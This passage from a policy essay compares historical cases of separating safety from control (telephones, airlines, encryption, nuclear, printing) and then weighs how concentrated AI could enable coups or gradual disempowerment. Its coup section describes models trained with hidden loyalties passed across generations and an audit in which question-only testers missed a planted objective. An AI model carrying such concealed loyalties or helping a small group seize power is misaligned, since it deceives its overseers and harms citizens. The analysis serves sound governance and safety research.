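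The evidence that the network stayed safe is less direct. When the FCC asked in 1999 whether the limits were still necessary, equipment manufacturers and telephone companies all said yes. The FCC then let private bodies write the standards and let manufacturers declare that their own products complied, but it continued to settle disputes itself (FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment*, 2001). It probably would not have done this if it had seen serious damage. According to History of Computer Communications, the FCC did make at least one mistake in the 1970s, when it assumed that a battery-powered answering machine could not cause harm, but a design error meant that it could.

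Part 68 offers little guidance on handling the misuse of AI, because it did not regulate what people did with their telephones. A telephone used for fraud could pass the electrical tests. The burden of proof may not carry over to AI either. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision as allowing a ban only if a device actually harmed the network or probably would. That rule is reasonable for equipment that a company can disconnect, but it would be risky for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

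### Airlines

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. It admitted no new major airline in 40 years, which benefited the existing ones. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated safety. When economists proposed ending the Board's control, opponents warned that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training.

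The U.S. *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* opened the industry to competition and left safety regulation in place. Congress stated that it intended "no diminution" of safety and ordered the transportation secretary to report every year on how the Act was affecting safety.

Several studies have compared accidents before and after airline deregulation. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) covers large jet airlines. Slides from Northwestern University (2012) cover scheduled domestic flights by established airlines. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews earlier research, including estimates of a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight.

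| Measure | Before deregulation | After deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per departure (Moses and Savage) | 1970–78 | 36 per cent lower in 1979–87 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures (Northwestern University) | 0.46 in 1970–78 | 0.22 in 1979–85 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings (Northwestern University) | 0.42 in 1970–78 | 0.30 in 1979–85 |
| Passenger's risk of death per flight (Rose) | 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 | 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86 |

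Accident rates had been falling for decades before deregulation, so these figures do not show that it made flying safer. Rose estimated the trend from 1955 to 1977 and compared later years with it. Accident rates in those years followed the trend closely, though they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, and she found no statistically significant effect of deregulation. Flying also became much safer in the rest of the world. MIT News reports that the global risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better aircraft and procedures probably explain most of the improvement everywhere.

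The opponents' worry about price competition had some basis, since airlines under financial pressure seem to have been somewhat more dangerous. Rose found that when an airline's profit margin rose by five percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 5 per cent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 per cent lower. New airlines also had a worse record than established ones. Their risk of death in 1979–86 was 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million for established airlines, though the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents.

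Moses and Savage offer a simple way to think about these results. They write the level of safety, S, as

S = f(E, B, C)

where E stands for the economic incentives on airlines, B for government surveillance and C for shared infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed E. The authors argue that the government should have increased B and C in response, since there were more airlines to inspect and more flights to direct, but that it did not increase them enough. Accidents fell anyway, while pilots became less experienced and airlines postponed more repairs. Similarly, an AI testing body with enough staff to examine five developers could not do the same job for fifty.

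The FAA itself had a conflict of interest until 1996, because Congress had told it to promote aviation as well as to regulate it. In May of that year a jet belonging to ValuJet, a low-cost airline founded after deregulation, crashed in Florida and killed everyone on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting the airline cut costs at the expense of safety, and Congress removed the duty to promote the industry, as Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

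Serious airline accidents are now rare, but they still happen. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports no deaths on board scheduled US airlines in 2024, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 64 on a single US flight in 2025.

Amodei modeled his testing proposal on the FAA, which is a good model for preventing accidents. Airlines do not want their aircraft to crash, and crashes are public and easy to count. Certification does much less to stop people who want to cause harm. On 11 September 2001, hijackers used properly certified aircraft to kill almost 3,000 people. The government responded by requiring stronger cockpit doors and stricter passenger screening, which limit who can get near the controls. Aviation is the best example of an industry that separates safety from economic control, but it still relies on access control to prevent deliberate attacks.

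### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the Cold War the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their communications. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had great influence over which products received a licence, so an agency that benefited from weak security had a say in how secure private communications could be.

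In the 1990s companies could easily export software only if its encryption keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to break one with ordinary office workstations and a few larger machines. The version of the Netscape browser sold inside the United States used 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible values, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long.

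In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. This government-designed chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Critics objected that everyone's security would then depend on those agencies. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a technical flaw. Each call carried a field that identified the key, and the chip checked the field with a 16-bit number. A user could try forged fields until one passed, which took at most tens of thousands of attempts, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. Few people bought the telephones, and the administration dropped the plan.

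Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the export rules in court because he needed a licence to publish his code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority considered source code read by programmers to be a form of speech. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline for some decisions, and did not let applicants ask a court to review a refusal. The ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case. Before the court could rehear it, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government.

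The old export restrictions, which the government had introduced in the name of national security, still left Americans exposed to attack 15 years after it had lifted most of them. Many websites had kept the weak "export-grade" settings so that they could communicate with old foreign browsers. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker who sat between a browser and a website changed the browser's request so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The website sent a weak key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break that key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power and read or alter the traffic. Two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, followed within a year.

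Officials were right that encryption would sometimes block investigators. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a mass shooter's phone. Nobody can count the crimes that easier surveillance would have prevented, so encryption's overall effect on safety is uncertain. Its benefit to banks, shops and private correspondence is much easier to see.

The main difference from AI is that encryption mostly protects its user, while a capable model can also be used to attack other people. Encryption is also easy to reproduce. Bernstein could write his program alone, and supporters of another program, PGP, printed its code in a book so that they could export it legally, but no individual can rebuild a frontier model from a book. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for model weights, since the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people read source code to exchange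 ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way.

### Nuclear technology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any of the other restrictions. It made the US government the only lawful owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of the facilities that produced it in quantity. It also classed information about making weapons, producing fissile material or generating nuclear power as "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone thought of it unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The stated danger was that other countries would build the bomb.

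In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces this secrecy back to physicists who began to withhold their own papers before the government asked them to. He describes how people inside the system disputed it from the start, including scientists and officials who thought it hindered research and public debate. The system preserved the monopoly only until 1949, when the Soviet Union, which had spies in the wartime bomb project, tested a weapon. Much like the export-control letter of June 2026, the Act made no exception for allies. Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb, tested its own in 1952.

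Secrecy also hid information that would not have helped a foreign bomb-maker. In 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission told colleagues to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. This is an unusually clear case of national security serving as a pretext, because the official wrote down the real reason. The public did not learn the full story until the 1990s.

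Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting private companies own and run reactors under licence, and the Commission released much of the information they needed. The Commission had to both promote and regulate the new industry. This conflict of interest was a key reason Congress broke it up in 1974, according to the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over research and promotion.

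The results for safety were mixed. No privately operated US reactor has had a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which happened in a state-run industry. But a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety, even though regulation was its only purpose.

Sharing the technology abroad had a more serious consequence. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Of the five histories, this is the clearest case of wider access contributing to the danger that the original restriction was meant to prevent.

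Uranium is much easier to control than computer chips, a difference missing from CIA director John Ratcliffe's comparison of advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Uranium enriched enough for a bomb has few other uses, but the same processor can be used to forecast the weather, design a drug, recommend a film or train a model that helps hackers, and inspectors cannot tell from the hardware which it is doing. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the largest training runs are still easy to spot, but that does not help with a dangerous model that has already been trained.

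### Printing

The English Parliament passed a Licensing Act in 1662, two years after the monarchy was restored following a civil war. Its stated purpose was to stop seditious, treasonable and heretical books. An official had to approve every book before it was printed. For example, bishops and universities examined works of religion and philosophy, and the king's ministers examined those on politics. The Act confined printing almost entirely to London, Oxford and Cambridge and set out to reduce the number of master printers to 20.

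The Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, helped to enforce these rules, and its officers could search buildings for illegal presses. Publishers also had to enter each book in the Company's register, which in practice gave the member who registered it a permanent monopoly on printing it. The guild therefore had a strong commercial reason to support censorship, whatever its members thought about heresy, so it corresponds to the bootleggers in Yandle's account and the bishops to the Baptists.

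The Act applied only for a limited period, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. In 1695 the House of Commons refused. The philosopher John Locke had complained that the Company's monopoly made editions of classical authors expensive and bad. The Commons' own list of objections was also mostly practical, and included the monopoly, the searches of private houses and the delays to imported books. Members could therefore let the Act expire without agreeing on a principle of free expression.

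Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still punish authors and printers after publication. In 1719 it hanged a young printer, John Matthews, for treason over a pamphlet that supported a rival claimant to the throne. The Company asked Parliament to restore its privileges, and Parliament eventually passed the narrower Copyright Act of 1710. It protected new books for 14 years, or 28 if the author was still alive when the first term ended, and required no censor's approval.

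It is hard to judge whether the country became less safe, because too much else had changed since 1662 for anyone to say what licensing would have prevented. Supporters of the rival royal line rebelled in 1715 and 1745, and printed propaganda may have helped them, but both rebellions failed and England did not return to civil war.

Ending licensing also did more to spread printing than ending safety restrictions could do to spread frontier AI. A tradesman could afford a press, so hundreds of people entered the trade once the legal barrier was gone. Only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, with or without a licence. The potential harms also differ, because a pamphlet can do harm only by persuading people to act, while an AI agent can break into a computer system by itself.

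### What made separation possible

Safety was easiest to separate from control where outsiders could test for the danger, where someone other than the controller did the checking, and where society could recover from a mistake.

| Technology | Could outsiders test for the danger? | Who checked after control loosened? | Could people recover from a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Yes, with electrical measurements | The FCC, later private certifiers | Yes, by disconnecting the device |
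| Airlines | Largely, through inspections and accident records | The FAA | The victims could not, but each crash was limited and investigators learned from it |
| Encryption | They could test its strength, but not the loss to intelligence | Independent cryptographers | Usually, through software updates |
| Nuclear technology | Yes for materials, less so for intentions | National regulators and international inspectors | Partly from a reactor accident, not from a nuclear war |
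| Printing | No | Courts, after publication | Usually |
| AI | Partly, and better for cyberattacks than for biology | Government institutes and private testers, mostly without power to block a release | Yes for many failures of a hosted model, no for released weights or a pandemic |

Cybersecurity is the area where AI most resembles the telephone network, because testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice system, and different teams can repeat the test. But these tests measure what a model can do, while the Part 68 tests measured whether a device would cause harm. A model that finds software flaws gets the same test result whether a defender or a thief is using it. A standard for AI would therefore also have to cover safeguards, which are harder to test because attackers keep inventing new ways around them.

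The telephone panel offers some encouragement. Regulators in the 1970s depended on AT&T for almost all technical knowledge about the network, much as AI regulators now depend on the leading developers. The panel, which included both insiders and outsiders, still agreed within about a year on what the harms were and how to prevent them. This was possible because AT&T supplied information and staff, and Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside each company would require roughly the same of AI developers.

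AI already has independent testers, including AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, but they can do little to stop a release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes US exports. The FAA and the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted their industries while regulating their safety for decades before Congress changed their duties. In the FAA's case, Congress acted only after a fatal crash.

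Uses of AI differ most in how easily people can recover from a mistake. A mistake about a hosted model can be as easy to correct as one about a telephone, as long as someone notices it before serious harm occurs. For open weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, the nuclear history is more relevant, and it least supports the view that wide access is safe.

Those who had control rarely gave it up voluntarily. A court and a regulator took away AT&T's veto, legislators withdrew the protection that the airlines and the stationers had enjoyed, and the government relaxed its encryption rules while it was losing in court. The expiry date in the Licensing Act worked because the power to renew it lay with the Commons, which was separate from the Company that profited and the ministers who censored. An AI restriction would lack this safeguard if its author could renew it.

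These changes were also slow. Twenty-nine years passed between the Hush-A-Phone complaint and the court decision that upheld Part 68. Open AI models now trail the frontier by months, so a dispute that took even three years would end after the model had become obsolete.

Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often loosening control is safe. Historians remember these disputes partly because the restrictions later looked excessive. Including opioid painkillers, which US doctors began to prescribe much more freely in the 1990s, would make loosening control look considerably more dangerous. Even five cases picked at random would prove little. If loosening control led to disaster 45 per cent of the time, five attempts in a row would still all avoid it about one time in 20 (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). Bostrom's urn raises a further problem, because a civilisation that released a devastating technology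 might not survive to record it.

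## Whether concentrated AI capability threatens democratic institutions

The people who controlled older technologies still depended on other people. England's censors needed guild officers to search for illegal presses, and the US government needed many thousands of scientists and workers to build its bombs. If obedient AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a president or chief executive could give an order that no other person would have to carry out.

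Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls the need for human cooperation an implicit guardrail. Employees can expose a crime that their employer wants to hide, and Fisher believes most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. There have been many exceptions, but a ruler who plans an atrocity can never be sure that people will obey.

A made-up example shows how much replacing people with AI could matter. Suppose carrying out an illegal order takes 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping it. The chance that nobody stops it is about 0.6 per cent (0.95<sup>100</sup>). If AI takes over 90 of the jobs and always obeys, the chance rises to about 60 per cent (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

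Many officials go along with an order because their colleagues do. Copies of one AI model would act even more alike, so a thousand robots running it would probably all obey or all refuse. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could therefore protect people better than human soldiers do. That protection would depend on who wrote the model's rules and who could change them.

### How a small group could seize power

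*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of where concentrated AI capability could lead. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes power illegitimately by using AI in place of human cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, but do not estimate how many of them would attempt a coup.

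They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computers performing about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion digital workers at once. Even 1 million is far more than any company's research staff.

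Plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces did not step in. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- *AI workforces loyal to a leader.* A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey orders. In a crisis, an army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do when an order breaks the law.
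- *Hidden loyalties.* A developer could train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Once AI does most of a company's research, its chief executive could have each generation of models pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army buys one.
- *Exclusive access to decisive abilities.* A few people could have much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it to hack military systems, design weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

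These dangers make one another worse. For instance, someone with exclusive access to the AI system that is best at research could give a model a secret loyalty that nobody else's tools would detect. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors searched a model for an objective that its makers had planted. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

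Safety restrictions mainly affect exclusive access. A company that withholds a hacking model from the public, and perhaps from most of its staff, may still let its chief executive use it without monitoring. The table compares how restriction and wide access affect each danger.

| Danger | Effect of restricting access | Effect of giving everyone access | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforces | Little | Little, because a citizen's own AI does not change whom the army's robots obey | Rules on which orders AI must refuse, and command divided among several officials |
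| Hidden loyalties | Harder to detect if outsiders have weaker models | Some help, especially if outsiders can study the weights and training data | Independent audits and several competing suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Directly worse | Smaller gap, though criminals gain the same abilities and developers keep their head start | Sharing among institutions that watch one another |

Davidson and colleagues would share some AI abilities more widely than others. They would share strategic advice widely, usually with the public, because it helps people hold their own against a better-advised government. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, and several parties would monitor how they used them. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research. Military abilities would stay out of public hands, but more than one government body would oversee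 them.

This approach is sensible because the two dangers grow in different ways. Sharing a model among twenty institutions does a great deal to prevent a monopoly, and if all twenty are careful, it does little to arm terrorists. The weakness is that it relies on every one of them, since a single leak of the weights would turn limited sharing into an open release.

Davidson and colleagues also hope that contracts can provide some restraint, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But in its later dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could exclude the company and buy AI elsewhere. Contract terms therefore restrain a government only if its other suppliers insist on them too, or if a legislature makes them law.

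### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that requires no plotters. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they cannot function without human participation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and governments educate people partly because they need skilled workers to tax.

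AI could weaken both links. Companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that automated, and a state might automate its offices and army to keep up with rivals. Taxes on AI profits could then replace taxes on wages. Citizens would still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure from one area to undermine protections in another, for example when companies use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on automation.

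Giving everyone access to the best models would not prevent this and might speed it up, because every employer could then replace workers cheaply. Spreading ownership of AI would help more, since people with a share of the profits would still have money to spend. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could become richer while losing influence over decisions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people usually notice a threat, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives.

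This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast but a weaker objection to the mechanism, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and why it might fail. Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts work because employers and governments need the people who take part. Resistance will therefore be most effective before AI has replaced those people, and if they wait for clear proof that they have lost influence, they may have little left to use.

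### Evidence from armies, oil and surveillance

Nobody has yet seen a state that can do without its people, so researchers can test only parts of the argument. One part is that rulers grant rights to people whose help they need. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using records of conscription and voting rights since 1817. They excluded countries where all men could already vote, leaving 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year. In 47 of them, the country extended the vote to more men across class lines.

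| Situation | Estimated chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | About 1.5 per cent |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3 per cent |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9 per cent |

If those yearly chances held steady, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 9 per cent during four years of peace. The estimates control for wealth, urbanisation, inequality and dependence on oil and minerals. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom almost no state drafted, so the result is less likely to reflect just a general wartime mood for reform.

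Other results from the same research count against the larger argument. Conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies in other respects, and it did not protect democracies from coups. Conscripts helped to overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. A coup attempt against Charles de Gaulle in France failed because conscripts disobeyed, but Ingesson and colleagues regard that as an exception. They suspect that ordinary soldiers struggle to coordinate a refusal and that officers' attitudes matter more. Replacing privates with machines may therefore remove less protection than Fisher supposes, and replacing officers could remove more.

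The study also concerns how people gained the vote, and they may keep it after the original reason for granting it disappears. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. But both still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

Research on oil is closer to the case of a government that does not need its taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some evidence that this is because oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy loyalty and pay for repression.

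Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not lead to dictatorship in the long run, and might have helped democracy slightly. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appears in the same data from about 1980 onward. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized it.

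If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who collects the money and whether anyone can hold them to account. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. AI revenue may similarly do more to keep dictatorships in place than to destroy old democracies. The comparison probably understates the danger in one respect, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, work that AI might take over.

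Evidence on AI itself comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, matched records of almost 3 million government contracts with news reports of local unrest. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the researchers used changes in the weather, which affect how much people protest but are unrelated to politics. Weather that usually encouraged protest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new software, including commercial products.

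The news reports may miss protests that censors hid. Because China was already a dictatorship, the study also does not show that AI can turn a democracy into one. Police officers still had to make the arrests. Facial recognition was an ordinary commercial product, not a secret model available to a few. It gave the authorities more control because they could put cameras in the streets and no independent court could stop them from using the recordings. Giving protesters the same software would not have reduced that control.

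### Coups and elected incumbents

Whether governments should have the power to switch off AI models depends partly on how democracies fail. That power seems to protect democracy if the main danger is a general or a company head who seizes control from outside, but it gives another tool to an elected leader who wants to dismantle the limits on his own office.

Coups still happen. Our World in Data lists Madagascar, Niger and Sudan among the countries where coups or civil wars have recently toppled elected governments. According to Re: Russia, Freedom House, which rates political freedom worldwide, counted military coups, the suppression of protests and leaders' attempts to change constitutions in their own favour among the causes of the sharpest declines in freedom in 2025.

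Gradual erosion by incumbents affects more countries. In 2019 Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg estimated that it accounted for about 70 per cent of the declines in democracy since the mid-1990s. The newest figures come from V-Dem, a research project in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate democracy in almost every country. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Governments censored the media more in 32 of the 44 and repressed civic groups more in 30. Carolina Plescia of the University of Vienna, interviewed for Rudolphina's *The third wave of autocratisation*, explains that elections often stay formally intact while other institutions weaken from within.

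The United States followed this pattern unusually fast. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years, while their measures of elections held steady. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in V-Dem's overall index of liberal democracy. Five of those falls followed military coups, and the sixth came in Tunisia after the president seized extra powers.

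Some political scientists distrust these ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy, and that the experts doing the rating may have become more pessimistic. Our World in Data counts 165 countries with elected governments and parliaments in 2025, down modestly from a peak of 176 in 2016. But a count of elected governments would miss most of what V-Dem found in the United States, where elections continued and Congress lost influence.

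On this evidence, established democracies have more to fear from incumbents than from outsiders. A law that lets a president decide alone which AI models people may use would give a new power to the official the other branches already find hardest to restrain. The export-control letter of June 2026 worked this way, since the Commerce Department needed no vote in Congress and no judge's approval. This is a reason to let a court or legislature quickly reverse a government's decision to cut off access, but not a reason to deny governments that power altogether.

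### The nuclear monopoly and large companies

Sceptics can point out that democracy has survived extreme concentrations of power before. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its president commanded them. Voters still gave the opposition both houses of Congress in 1946, and Harry Truman faced a close election in 1948.

The US nuclear monopoly under Truman is a reassuring precedent for weapons, but less so for AI. A bomb cannot arrest a judge, read a million private messages or run a tax office, so Truman needed as many officials and soldiers to govern the country as he would have without it. The monopoly therefore does not show what happens when a technology replaces the people a ruler depends on.

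Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons damaged democracy. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs the cooperation of many soldiers. A president can order a nuclear attack without either. Richard Nixon reportedly told visitors in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Scarry thinks a country that lets one person do this has given up government by consent where consent matters most.

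She probably blames nuclear weapons for too much. Congress never declared war in Korea or Vietnam either, and the United States fought both with conventional weapons and conscripts. But she identifies a kind of harm that the sceptics overlook. Elections, newspapers and courts continued, but they could no longer check one enormously important decision. AI could harm democracy in the same partial way, for example if a president could order mass surveillance that no court reviewed.

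Large companies have also coexisted with democracy. Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of US oil, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. AT&T lost its local telephone companies in 1984. Both firms had great political influence, but they needed employees and customers, and they could not resist a court order by force.

The British East India Company did have the means, with about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, and it governed much of India until the British state took over its powers in 1858. Britain's Parliament survived the company's rise, but Indians had no vote in that Parliament and no other peaceful way to remove the company. An American AI company today has no army, but people in other countries who depend on its models are in a weaker position than Americans, who can at least elect the government that regulates it.

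### When dangerous capability spreads

Wide access also carries a political risk, because if many people could cause a catastrophe, frightened voters might accept government powers they would otherwise reject, as Bostrom's argument for surveillance in a vulnerable world suggests. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this.

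In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The emergencies may not have caused the erosion, because countries that declare them are often in trouble already. A leader who wants more power may also welcome an emergency or invent one. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure with AI, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency rule.

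Supporters of gating can therefore argue that it protects democracy as well as lives, since a few months of restricted access do less damage than a panic after a massacre. This argument is stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, which are already frequent and have mostly not led to emergency rule. It also assumes that gating works. If gating fails, the public may face an attack and an emergency after already accepting central control.

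### Does Mythos bring coups closer?

The debate about AI and coups became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Some commentators argued that a model this good at hacking reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Others worried more that one company was choosing who could defend themselves. They expected governments and plotters to pressure or infiltrate Anthropic for as long as no one else had a comparable model. Sceptics replied that skilled hackers can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that a break-in rarely decides who governs.

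The most dramatic possibility, hacking an army of robots, is still remote because no country has replaced its soldiers with robots. A nearer danger is that hacking could help human soldiers carry out a coup. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, and officers who might resist decide it is too late. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could create that impression by breaking into military communications. Hackers could also interfere with an election. In Guinea-Bissau in 2025, armed men stormed the electoral commission and destroyed ballot papers, according to Re: Russia. Hackers in another country could do similar damage to electronic results, though they could not erase paper ballots.

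To hold on to power afterwards, plotters would still need soldiers in the streets and officials willing to take orders, and Mythos supplies neither. The model would help most in a country with weak institutions and a divided army, where plotters already have some troops and need only a short period of confusion. It adds much less danger where officers would refuse to join.

The monopoly was also brief, because the open model GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone in less than five months. Plotters and people defending an election can now both use such a model without anyone's permission. Mythos-class AI has probably made political sabotage easier, but it has not created the exclusive, decisive advantage that Davidson and colleagues fear.

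A lead of the same length could matter far more later. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely, better software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, the short leads of 2026 are a poor guide to how much later leads will matter.

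### Use, ownership and unreviewed authority

Concentrated use, in which only a few people can run the best models, has so far been the least serious form of concentration for democracy, because it has been brief and because people in power can do great harm with technology that anyone can buy, as China's use of facial recognition shows. It would become the most serious form if one group gained a lead of several years.

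Concentrated ownership lasts longer, because few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. It gives companies money and influence, and it could eventually give governments an income that does not depend on their citizens. But the histories of oil and large companies suggest that democracies can survive concentrated ownership if they can still tax the owners, regulate them and break them up.

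Unreviewed authority matters most, because it removes those remedies. Someone has it when they can decide whom an AI system obeys, whom it watches or who may use it, and nobody else can examine and reverse the decision. A chief executive can have it over a model's hidden instructions, and a president can have it over an emergency order. Spreading models widely does little to change either case, and moving control from a company to a government only changes who has the authority.

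Review has to be competent as well as independent. A court cannot judge a surveillance system it does not understand, and a legislature with weak AI may be unable to follow what an executive with strong AI is doing. Courts, legislatures, auditors and opposition parties therefore need access to models about as capable as those they are supposed to check. For the most dangerous abilities, giving these institutions access would protect democracy more than a public release would, and would give the abilities to far fewer people.
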